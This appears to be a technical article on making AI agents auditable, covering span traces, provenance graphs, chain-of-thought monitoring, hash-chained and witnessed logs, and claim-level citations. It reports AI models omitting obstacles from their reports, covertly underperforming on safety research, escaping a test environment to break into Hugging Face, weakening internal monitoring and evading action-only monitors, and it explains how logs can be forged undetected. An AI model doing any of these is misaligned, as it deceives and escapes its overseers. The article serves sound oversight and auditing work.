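Following the plan closely was not always best. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when a problem was easy. Each model also failed to reliably fix 4 to 16 bugs with a plan that it reliably fixed without one. In these cases, the standard plan led the model to write a faulty test and then try repeatedly to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug, although it may have remembered the solution from training. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using adherence to flag possible problems rather than as a target.

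High adherence also doesn't prove that the plan guided the agent. Even without a plan, one of the models, Devstral-small, mostly went through the same four phases. Only repeated runs with and without the plan can show whether it influenced the agent.

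## Logging what the agent did and what it said it was doing

The revised plan for the updated brief refers to call 12, the failed attempt to open AKOS's page. An auditor can check that reference only if the harness recorded the call. The agent may also have explained why it turned to another page. A log can hold both, but the explanation is much weaker evidence than the recorded call.

### Traces and spans

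A trace consists of spans. Each span records one timed operation, such as a model call or a web search, and links to the operation that started it. These links arrange the events as a tree. Part of the trace for the updated brief might look like this:

```
workflow: update-brief
  agent: page-reader (step 4)
    model call: requests AKOS's page
    tool call: open_page, error 404
    model call: reports the missing page
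  agent: log-editor (step 3)
    ...
```

The links matter most when agents work in parallel. A list sorted by time would mix their calls together, and an inspector would have to guess which agent made each one.

A useful record of call 12 would contain these fields:

| Field | Value for call 12 |
|---|---|
| Run | `update-2027-09` |
| Span, and the span that started it | `31`, started by `28` (page reader) |
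| Time | 6 September 2027, 10:14:07 to 10:14:08 UTC |
| Model requested, and model that answered | The same full identifier for both |
| Prompt version | Hash of the page reader's instructions |
| Input | Link to the stored text that the model read |
| Tool and arguments | `open_page`, with the address of AKOS's page |
| Result | None |
| Error | `404`, page not found |
| Cost | 18,400 input tokens and 350 output tokens |
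| Authority | The user, who approved the plan; read-only access to the web |

Because the error has its own field, an auditor can tell a missing page from a page with no dates. The two model identifiers would differ if the provider had substituted another model. The authority field should also record how the call was approved, since a classifier or a saved permission rule may have allowed it without any person seeing it.

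A trace splits this record between two spans. The model call's span records the model, prompt and tokens, and the tool call's span records the arguments, result and error. Both spans have the page reader as their parent in the tree above, so the parent link doesn't show which model call requested the page. The harness should also store a link from the tool call to the model call that requested it.

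### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give many of these fields common names, so one program can read traces from several harnesses. For example, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `gen_ai.request.model` as the model requested and `gen_ai.response.model` as the model that generated the response. Other fields identify the agent, its version and the conversation, and count the tokens. Another records why the model stopped writing, which can show that an answer hit its length limit.

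The listed fields for agents include token counts but not the price or the name of the person who authorised the run. Both are entries in the table, so a developer has to add them.

The conventions still have the status "Development", so names and fields can change. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, says they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by late August. It advises developers to adopt them but keep track of the version. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing logging libraries to keep producing the older format unless a developer opts in to the new one, so old and new traces, or traces from two different libraries, may use different names for the same thing.

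The biggest trap for an inspector is that OpenTelemetry doesn't record instructions and messages by default. A guide from the database vendor Greptime (2026) shows how to add logging to a Python program in one line, but the developer has to turn on the capture of prompts and answers separately. Otherwise, the trace shows when each model call took place and how many tokens it used, but not the prompts or answers.

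OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* gives reasons for letting developers turn off prompt capture, including that users may type personal information into prompts and that long prompts can exceed what logging systems handle.

Much of a log's size comes from repetition. If an agent makes 20 model calls, and each adds 5,000 tokens to a context that the next call reads in full, logging every input in full would store 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050,000 tokens. Storing each piece of text once, and listing by hash which pieces each call received, would take about 100,000 tokens.

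### Why the harness should write the log

An agent with access to files could keep this log itself, but every entry would then be a declared record. The agent could forget a call or describe one it never made. Better models have not solved this problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reports that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi). An agent with that tendency might well have left the missing AKOS page out of its own log.

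*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes one way to have the harness write the log instead. The software wraps each public function of the agent's program. The wrapper writes one record when the function starts and another when it finishes or fails, then passes the result or error on unchanged. If the program crashes during a call, the log still contains the start record, with no matching end record.

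AgentTrace sorts its records into three kinds:

- operational records, which cover function calls, their timing and their errors
- cognitive records, which cover prompts, answers and any reasoning the model wrote
- contextual records, which cover web requests, database queries and other contact with outside systems

AgentTrace also patches common software libraries to create contextual records of what happens during a tool call. If a tool runs a program that fetches six web pages, a log of tool calls alone would show one event, but the contextual records include each fetch.

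The operational records store only summaries of arguments and results, which may not contain enough to check a quotation. Logging failures never stop the agent, so a run can finish with records missing. AlSayyad and colleagues report no test of whether the logs help anyone find a fault, and they call the overhead low without measuring it.

### What a list of events leaves out

Even a complete log doesn't show which results the model used. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a web page and later sends an email. A flat log records both events, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user's instructions or the model itself. If it came from the page, a stranger may have chosen the recipient.

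The updated brief has a milder version of this problem. The page reader opened the Commission's page, and the dates in the new brief match those on the page. But last year's evidence log was also in the context and contains the same dates, so the agent may have copied them from there and ignored the page. The trace, including its tree of spans, would look the same either way, because a parent link shows only which operation started another.

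Nor does the log show why the agent chose the Commission's page over another regulator's. The only direct explanation would be the agent's own.

### How much detail to keep

Logging in finer detail lets an inspector answer more questions, up to a point. The table applies five levels to the updated brief:

| Level | A question it can answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Who asked for the update, and what came out? | Very little |
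| Step | Which planned steps produced something? | Storing each step's input and output |
| Tool call | Which pages did the agent request, and what came back? | Copies of results, possibly with private data |
| Parameter | Where did the address in call 12 come from? | Following values from one call to another |
| Claim | Which passage supports the first date? | A judgement by a person or model for each claim |

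With only a run-level record, an auditor could see that the brief was wrong but not where the error began. Step-level records narrow the search, and the tool calls show what the agent received from outside.

The parameter level would help explain why call 12 failed. A program could search the earlier results for AKOS's address and find it in last year's evidence log, which would account for the dead link. Such a match shows only that the agent could have taken the address from the log. To confirm that it did, someone would have to change the address in the log and rerun the step.

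Claim-level records also require someone to compare each statement with its source, which is the subject of a later section.

Wang and colleagues recommend matching the level of logging to the risk of the task. Links between claims and sources may be enough for a low-risk system that answers questions from documents, but an agent that uses tools needs parameter-level records. An agent with long-term memory also needs a history of each stored item. A developer can mix levels within one run, for example by logging ordinary searches as tool calls and tracking individual parameters only for payments and outgoing messages.

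It is possible to go further and log individual tokens, but that is the most expensive option and still leaves influence and support unknown.

### From a trace to a provenance graph

To follow a piece of information through a run, an inspector needs links between data and operations as well as a tree of operations. W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a vocabulary for describing these links. Its three basic classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible), so "agent" here covers more than AI agents.

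Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend this vocabulary to workflows that use language models:

| PROV class | In PROV-AGENT | In the updated brief |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Prompts, responses and other data | The text of the Commission's page, the new brief |
| Activity | Tool runs, model calls and ordinary tasks | Opening the page, extracting the dates |
| Agent | AI agents, people and organisations | The page reader, the user |

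Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and an activity *was associated with* an agent. In the example, opening the page generated its text, and a model call used that text to generate a passage. A program can follow these links from the passage back to the page and to the prompt that told the agent to read it.

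AgentOps, an earlier system, is closer to ordinary tracing. AlSayyad and colleagues describe it as a hierarchy of spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and model calls. PROV-AGENT adds links to work that involves no AI, which matters if a model's output goes into an ordinary program.

Souza and colleagues developed PROV-AGENT around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, sensors supply data, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings, and a program scores them. An agent then chooses a setting using GPT-4o. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the print. If an engineer notices a strange decision on layer 2, they can query PROV-AGENT's records to trace it to the exact prompt and response behind it, and then to the sensor data.

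Another query runs forward from a decision to everything it may have affected, but it returns too much. Since every decision uses the previous one, a query from layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print would return all 998 later layers, including any that would have been the same whatever was decided at layer 2. PROV's *used* relation records that an input was present, whether or not it influenced the decision.

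The demonstration used an imitation of the printing workflow because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not ready. The demonstration showed that the queries run and return the right records. Souza and colleagues did not measure how often those records lead an engineer to the true cause of a fault.

### Written reasoning as a declared record

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. In the AKOS case, the agent might write that the page is gone and that the Commission's page is a more official source anyway. This gives an explanation that the tool calls don't contain, but it is only a record of what the agent said it was doing.

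*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, coverage and faithfulness. A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer, and is faithful if it reflects how the model reached that answer. The paper's tests measure legibility and coverage, so a high score would not show that an explanation is faithful.

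A harness may not receive the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI returns a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens. Anthropic can return the full text or a model-written summary, but omits the text by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A log should therefore state whether it contains the original reasoning, a summary or no reasoning text, because a summary could leave out a doubt the model expressed.

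### How often the reasoning omits what mattered

To test for omissions, researchers need to know what influenced an answer without asking the model. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. If a model changed its answer when the hint was present, the hint had influenced it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hint.

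The percentages may overstate the problem. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the original test counted as faithful under other measures.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this advantage might depend on how companies trained their models at the time. For example, training a model to produce final answers that people like could also change its reasoning, because the same parts of the model may produce both.

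That advantage has since shrunk. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in March 2026, most models could barely change how they reasoned when instructed to, which OpenAI considered a good sign. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases on one OpenAI test, while GPT-5.5 Thinking had managed only 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The test doesn't show how often Astra changes its reasoning unprompted. However, in some of OpenAI's simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning, so the tool calls were the only record of what it did.

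*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Choosing between two web pages takes far less thought than solving these problems, so an agent could easily make that choice without writing anything about it.

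The jump from 6 to 40 minutes was large. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) found that the length of tasks that models could complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, the jump would take 2.7 doublings, or almost three years. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

A change in design may partly explain why models show less of their reasoning. OpenAI recently altered its models so that they can compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, examined models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, attributes the decline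 in visible reasoning to growing ability, design, training methods and efforts to save computation. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation.

The OpenAI study also cautions against interpreting these results as evidence of deception. In some tests, the models with the most control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

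*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI on a clear recent case of silent influence. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist when it worked on AI safety. They then gave it otherwise matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capabilities work.

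In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks questionable but did not want to refuse openly. Only a controlled comparison revealed the effect of the description.

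### Why keep the reasoning anyway

An agent's recorded reasoning can be an investigator's best lead even when it is incomplete. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, wrote that the work would have been greatly hindered without transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

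Developers can also use old records to test new safeguards. OpenAI later ran the recorded activity from that incident through an expanded monitoring system, in which reviewer models read both reasoning and tool calls. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran this test, so an unfamiliar incident might be harder to catch. The result also doesn't show how much the reasoning helped the system detect the escape.

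Monitoring actions alone is not a safe substitute. In another of the UK institute's experiments, models tried to escape simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the version tested had its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

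More text does not always help a reviewer. In a simulation by the same institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots. Another possibility is that the reasoning made the violations sound justified. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for written reasoning to be useful in monitoring, including that the monitor catches the harm.

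A developer should store the agent's stated reasoning in its own field, marked as declared, and never use it to fill in the fields for actions or results. A cautious auditor could judge the actions and record a verdict before reading the reasoning, then note whether the reasoning changes that verdict. If it turns a "violation" into a "pass", the auditor should look for something in the instrumented records that justifies the change.

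## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and available

An auditor who relies on instrumented records needs to know that none are missing or altered. The harness operator usually stores these records and may have a reason to change them. For example, if the updated brief turned out to be wrong, the firm that sold it might want to add a false record of the agent opening AKOS's page.

A log can have three levels of protection. The keeper of a plain log can edit it undetected. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes. An attested log is also backed by a separate party or device.

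Wang and colleagues found no reports of tamper-evident or attested logs in the tracing systems they compared, which include AgentTrace and PROV-AGENT. A plain log is adequate for developers who debug their own agents, but an auditor often has to check agents run by someone else, who could have altered the log.

Published descriptions may leave out protections that exist, but a check of source code produced a similar result. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model inspected the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from a second vendor also found none.

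### How a hash chain works

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. Each entry stores a fingerprint, or hash, computed from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint:

fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint, content)

H is the hash function. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's content, and keeps the last three digits. Each entry's content is the status code a website returned, 200 for a page that opened and 404 for a missing page. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it uses 0.

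| Entry | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Call 11 | 200 | 7 × 0 + 200 = 200 | 200 |
| Call 12 | 404 | 7 × 200 + 404 = 1,804 | 804 |
| Call 13 | 200 | 7 × 804 + 200 = 5,828 | 828 |

Suppose someone changes call 12 from 404 to 200, so that the agent seems to have opened AKOS's page. An auditor who recomputes the fingerprint gets 7 × 200 + 200 = 1,600, whose last three digits are 600, but the entry contains 804. If the forger also changes 804 to 600, the check fails at call 13 instead, because that entry contains 828 and the recomputed fingerprint is 400. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every later fingerprint.

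The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the content of call 12 to 1,404 would also produce the fingerprint 804. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find different content with the same fingerprint.

### What a chain misses

Three kinds of falsification leave a valid chain:

- **An event never logged.** The harness skips call 12 and writes call 13 straight after call 11. Call 13 gets the fingerprint 600, and every entry passes.
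- **A cut-off end.** Someone deletes call 13. The remaining fingerprints, 200 and 804, are still correct.
- **A full rewrite.** The forger changes call 12 and recomputes everything after it. The new chain, 200, 600 and 400, is valid too.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a chain exposes a harness that writes false entries. They added a chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

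Harnesses also omit events without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model requests three at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found calls missing from the logs for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, with nothing to mark the gaps.

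Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered, so it can't replace a technical check. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of logs with one subtle alteration and 5% of the unaltered originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

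### Signatures and witnesses

An intruder can rewrite the whole log because anyone can compute an ordinary fingerprint. Bernstein, an open-source program for orchestrating agents, computes fingerprints with a secret key, a method called HMAC. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log* advises operators to keep the key off the disk that holds the log and to verify the chain on a schedule. With the key stored elsewhere, an intruder who reaches only that disk cannot produce a valid rewrite.

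The operator can still forge entries, because the operator holds the key. An auditor needs the same key to verify the chain, and so could forge entries too. Digital signatures prevent the auditor from doing this, because the auditor needs only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The operator still holds the private key and can sign a false log.

Copies held by others make it harder for the operator to rewrite the log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes Brian Kuan's open-source Python package, which writes a hash-chained log. Kuan recommends adding a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. In the toy example, the witness would hold "3 entries, 828". A log with its end cut off would have fewer than 3 entries, and the rewritten log would end in 400 instead of 828.

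Kuan has a financial interest in this advice because he plans to fund his work by running a witness service, but his reasoning is sound. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if the operator runs the append-only log, others still have to trust the operator.

A witness protects only entries that existed at its last check. If it checks every hour, a forger can rewrite up to an hour of entries without causing a mismatch. More frequent checks shorten this period, but the witness still cannot detect an event that the harness never logged.

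*Mandato* (2026) proposes a log with timestamped checkpoints and argues that an auditor could use them to verify completeness without trusting the operator. However, the checkpoints can do this only for entries that were logged, not for actions that were never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this limit by comparing two possible histories with the same log. In one, the agent did only what the log shows, while in the other it also sent an unapproved email that nobody logged. The signatures and checkpoints are identical in both, so an auditor cannot use them to tell which history is real.

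### A second record

To detect missing events, an auditor needs a record that the harness did not write. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. The two records alone don't show whether the agent sent the fourth through an unlogged path, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

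If the approval log is complete, one email without a logged approval is enough to refute the firm's claim. Supporting the claim requires records that would have revealed any unapproved email. If an hour of the approval log is lost, as in Zhao's example, an auditor cannot tell whether emails from that hour were approved, so reporting them as violations would be a mistake.

Dai and colleagues built a second record of coding agents' activity. A process outside the harness logged all traffic with the model, every program started and every file changed. Another program compared this record with the harness's log. An event that appeared only in the outside record had been left out of the harness's log, and one that appeared only in the harness's log had been invented or changed.

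With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations in logs from GPT-5.5 runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test on five log formats found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers expanded the list of text that harnesses legitimately add. A new format will probably need similar adjustments. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method's performance on longer runs is unknown.

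The two kinds of outside logging detect different kinds of falsification. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log, so the model traffic contained the same false result as the log. But the outside process had also recorded the test program's exit code, which indicated failure and so exposed the change in every run.

An operator could rewrite the outside record too. To test for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched. This check works only while the provider keeps the data. Retention can depend on the product, settings and contract, so a developer should confirm the current terms before relying on the check.

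Hardware can also help verify a log. *AI Identity* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove which code they are running. Such a proof could show that nobody had modified the logging software, but not that the software records everything. For example, an unmodified SWE-agent omits calls from its log.

### Keeping the agent away from its log

An agent that can edit its log can erase the record of an error, and one that can change its monitoring can stop the recording altogether. It might damage the record without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting a log while tidying up files. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring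 system*.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two security controls from the US standards agency NIST, one on dividing duties and the other on protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. For an agent, these controls mean the recorder should run as a separate process, under an account the agent cannot use.

Halo-record and AgentTrace run inside the agent's program. They are easy to install, but an agent that can edit the program could disable them. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the outside recorder its own database accounts and blocked every network route that didn't pass through it. No external connection bypassed the recorder in any of the 84 runs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further by keeping the log on a different machine from the agent.

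Approvals need the same separation. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues approvals had no matching entry. The confirmation shows only that the interface registered something under the user's account. A stronger record would come from the approval server and include the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

The developer also has to decide what the agent should do when logging fails. AgentTrace lets the agent continue, which is reasonable for a web search. Before a payment or a deletion, it would be safer for the agent to wait until logging works again. Keeping a second copy of the log elsewhere protects against ordinary loss. Kuan told Zorz that, according to Hugging Face, investigators of the July break-in could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

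### Full records and privacy

The log that is most useful to an auditor may also do the most harm if it leaks, because it can contain personal data, confidential documents and passwords that passed through a tool. Wang and colleagues point out that removing such material can also remove what a verifier would need to check.

One compromise is to store fingerprints instead of content. Halo-record stores a summary with sensitive details removed, along with fingerprints of the tool's arguments. An auditor who later obtains a document from its owner can use the fingerprint to check that it is the one the agent used, but nobody can recover a lost document from its fingerprint. The package finds sensitive details by looking for common patterns, so it might leave an unusual account number in the summary.

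Fingerprints of short values can also reveal the values. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can fingerprint them all almost instantly and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each value before computing the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the number is not in the log.

Another option is to keep the content but store it separately from the log. According to Bernstein's *Research activities*, the audit log for research reports contains only hashes, while the report and the pages it cites are in another store. The operator can then give more people access to the log than to the content.

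Sometimes an outsider should see only part of a log. Bernstein's *Multi-tenant audit-chain export* describes how an operator can extract one customer's entries and build a new chain from them. The new chain shows that the extract has not changed since the operator made it, but not that the operator included every entry.

A Merkle tree is a better way to prove that a particular entry belongs to the full log. The software pairs up the entries' fingerprints, hashes each pair, and repeats until one fingerprint remains. In a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), an auditor who has that last fingerprint needs only the entry and 20 other fingerprints to verify that the entry belongs, without reading anyone else's data.

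Deleting an entry breaks the chain, but data protection law lets people require an organisation to erase their data in some cases. The system in *aiAuthZ* therefore encrypts the content and calculates the chain from fingerprints. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content, keeps the entry and logs the erasure. The chain remains valid, but the entry may still show who did what and when, which can be personal data.

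*Right to History* (2026) proposes giving each person's data its own encryption key. Destroying the key makes all copies of the data unreadable, including those in backups, but this deletion method had not yet been implemented. The paper also suggests that legal logging duties may override some erasure requests for high-risk systems.

An operator can also look for unusual patterns without reading conversations. Suppose a research agent normally makes about 20 tool calls and one day makes 2,000, or contacts a payment service for the first time. Call counts and destination addresses are enough to flag either change. A named reviewer could then open that one trace, and the system would record the access. This method would miss a harmful email that resembles ordinary ones in size, timing and destination, so it can't replace content checks where a single message could do serious damage.

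### What the EU requires

The AI Act's logging duties, which apply from December 2027 at the earliest, leave most of these choices to developers. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
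- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- letting the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

The law sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A fingerprint of the matching image would probably not be enough, since the law requires the input itself.

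Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use the systems.

Article 12 doesn't mention tamper-evidence or require a second record. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may add detail, but ISO's standard on AI logging and its European counterpart were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

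The research-brief pipeline is almost certainly not a high-risk system, but the six-month minimum would be too short for it. The original run was in December 2026 and the update was in September 2027. If the user had deleted the first log after six months, nobody could check whether AKOS's page had been available during the original run.

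## Linking each statement in the output to its evidence

A complete, unaltered log can prove that an agent opened the European Commission's page before it wrote the updated brief, but not that the page supports the dates in the brief. To check the dates without reading every source in full, a reader needs a link from each statement to the passage it is based on.

### Splitting a report into claims

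The opening sentence of the original brief gives two dates, one for systems in the areas listed in Annex III and one for systems covered by product laws. If only the second date were wrong, a checker that judges whole sentences would reject the sentence, while a checker that splits it into two claims would reject only the second.

Each claim has to make sense alone, so the "it" in "it applies from 2 December 2027" has to be replaced with what it refers to. Splitting a sentence too finely can also drop a condition the claim needs. According to the brief, a system already on the market is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so a claim that left out the design condition would be false.

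Evaluation methods split reports in different ways. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the smallest separate claims, each with any addresses it cites. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits an answer into statements and labels those that don't help to answer the question, such as "That's a great question!". *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program to split a report into sentences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to every uncited sentence before it. A four-sentence paragraph with one citation at the end therefore yields four statements to check, even if the writer meant the citation to support only the last.

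### A record for each claim

An evidence record for the updated brief might look like this (the quotation is invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | `c1`: The AI Act's duties on automatic logs apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 |
| Exact passage | "The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III areas apply from 2 December 2027." |
| Source | Address of the Commission's page |
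| Retrieved | 6 September 2027, 10:16 UTC |
| Fingerprint | SHA-256 hash of the page as fetched |
| Verdict | Partial: the passage doesn't mention logs |

Claim `c1` needs a second record, with the same identifier, that quotes the logging duty in Article 12. Together, the two passages support the claim.

The verdict needs more options than yes and no. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, gives its model judge five: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. Failing to obtain a page doesn't count as a contradiction. Under these rules, a citation of AKOS's missing page would get "insufficient material".

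Bernstein's research reports use a similar record, with a claim identifier, a quotation, a source and a fingerprint. The software rejects a report if any claim has no citation, or if a citation has an empty quotation or refers to a page the run never fetched. Even months later, a user can run an offline check that recomputes the fingerprint of each stored page and searches the page for the quotation. This would catch the invented quotations that Claude Code's `/deep-research` script lets through.

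Checking that a quotation appears in the source would not catch a real quotation that fails to support the claim. In an example from Bernstein's documentation, the claim is that version 3.13 of a program ships an optional free-threaded build, and the quotation is just "free-threaded build". A page with the sentence "Version 3.13 has no free-threaded build" would also pass. Quoting whole sentences helps, but a person or model still has to judge whether they support the claim.

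### Why a web address is not enough

Web pages disappear, as AKOS's page did in the example. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites research finding that more than 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer worked, and that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. A link to a missing page gives an error, but if the publisher has edited the page, the link still opens and a reader can't tell that the agent saw different text.

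A fingerprint can show that a page has changed, but not what it used to contain, so the harness should also store a copy. A new advertisement or menu item changes the fingerprint too, so a mismatch with the live page doesn't prove that the cited passage changed. Storing the plain text that the model received also helps, because formatting codes in the raw page can break up a sentence and cause a search for the exact quotation to fail.

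### When to attach the citations

A model can cite sources while it writes, or a separate step can add citations to a finished draft, as Anthropic's citation agent does. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches using four methods of each kind, nearly all with a small Llama model. These are their main results, in percent:

| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
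|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37 | 75 | 21 | 42 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65 | 78 | 12 | 12 |
| REASONS (scientific sentences) | 97 | 99 | 27 | 26 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27 | 74 | 94 | 75 |

Adding citations after writing covered more of the expected sources on every dataset, but adding them during writing was more accurate on FEVER. Two human judges found that all claims had proper support in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing.

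However, Saxena and colleagues describe recall and coverage in almost the same words, which makes their measures confusing. They define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so if recall were the same as the 27% coverage on FEVER, correctness could be at most about 43%, but they report 94%. Citing while writing and citing afterward also used different methods, so the timing of the citations may not explain the whole difference. In some cases, giving the model retrieved documents mattered more than when it added citations. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

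Another option is to choose the quotations first and then write from them. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), 95% to 100% of citations made this way supported their statements. The share was significantly lower for two systems that added citations afterwards. The models tested are old, so the gap may have narrowed. Choosing quotations first suits a research pipeline, where the reader extracts passages before the writer starts.

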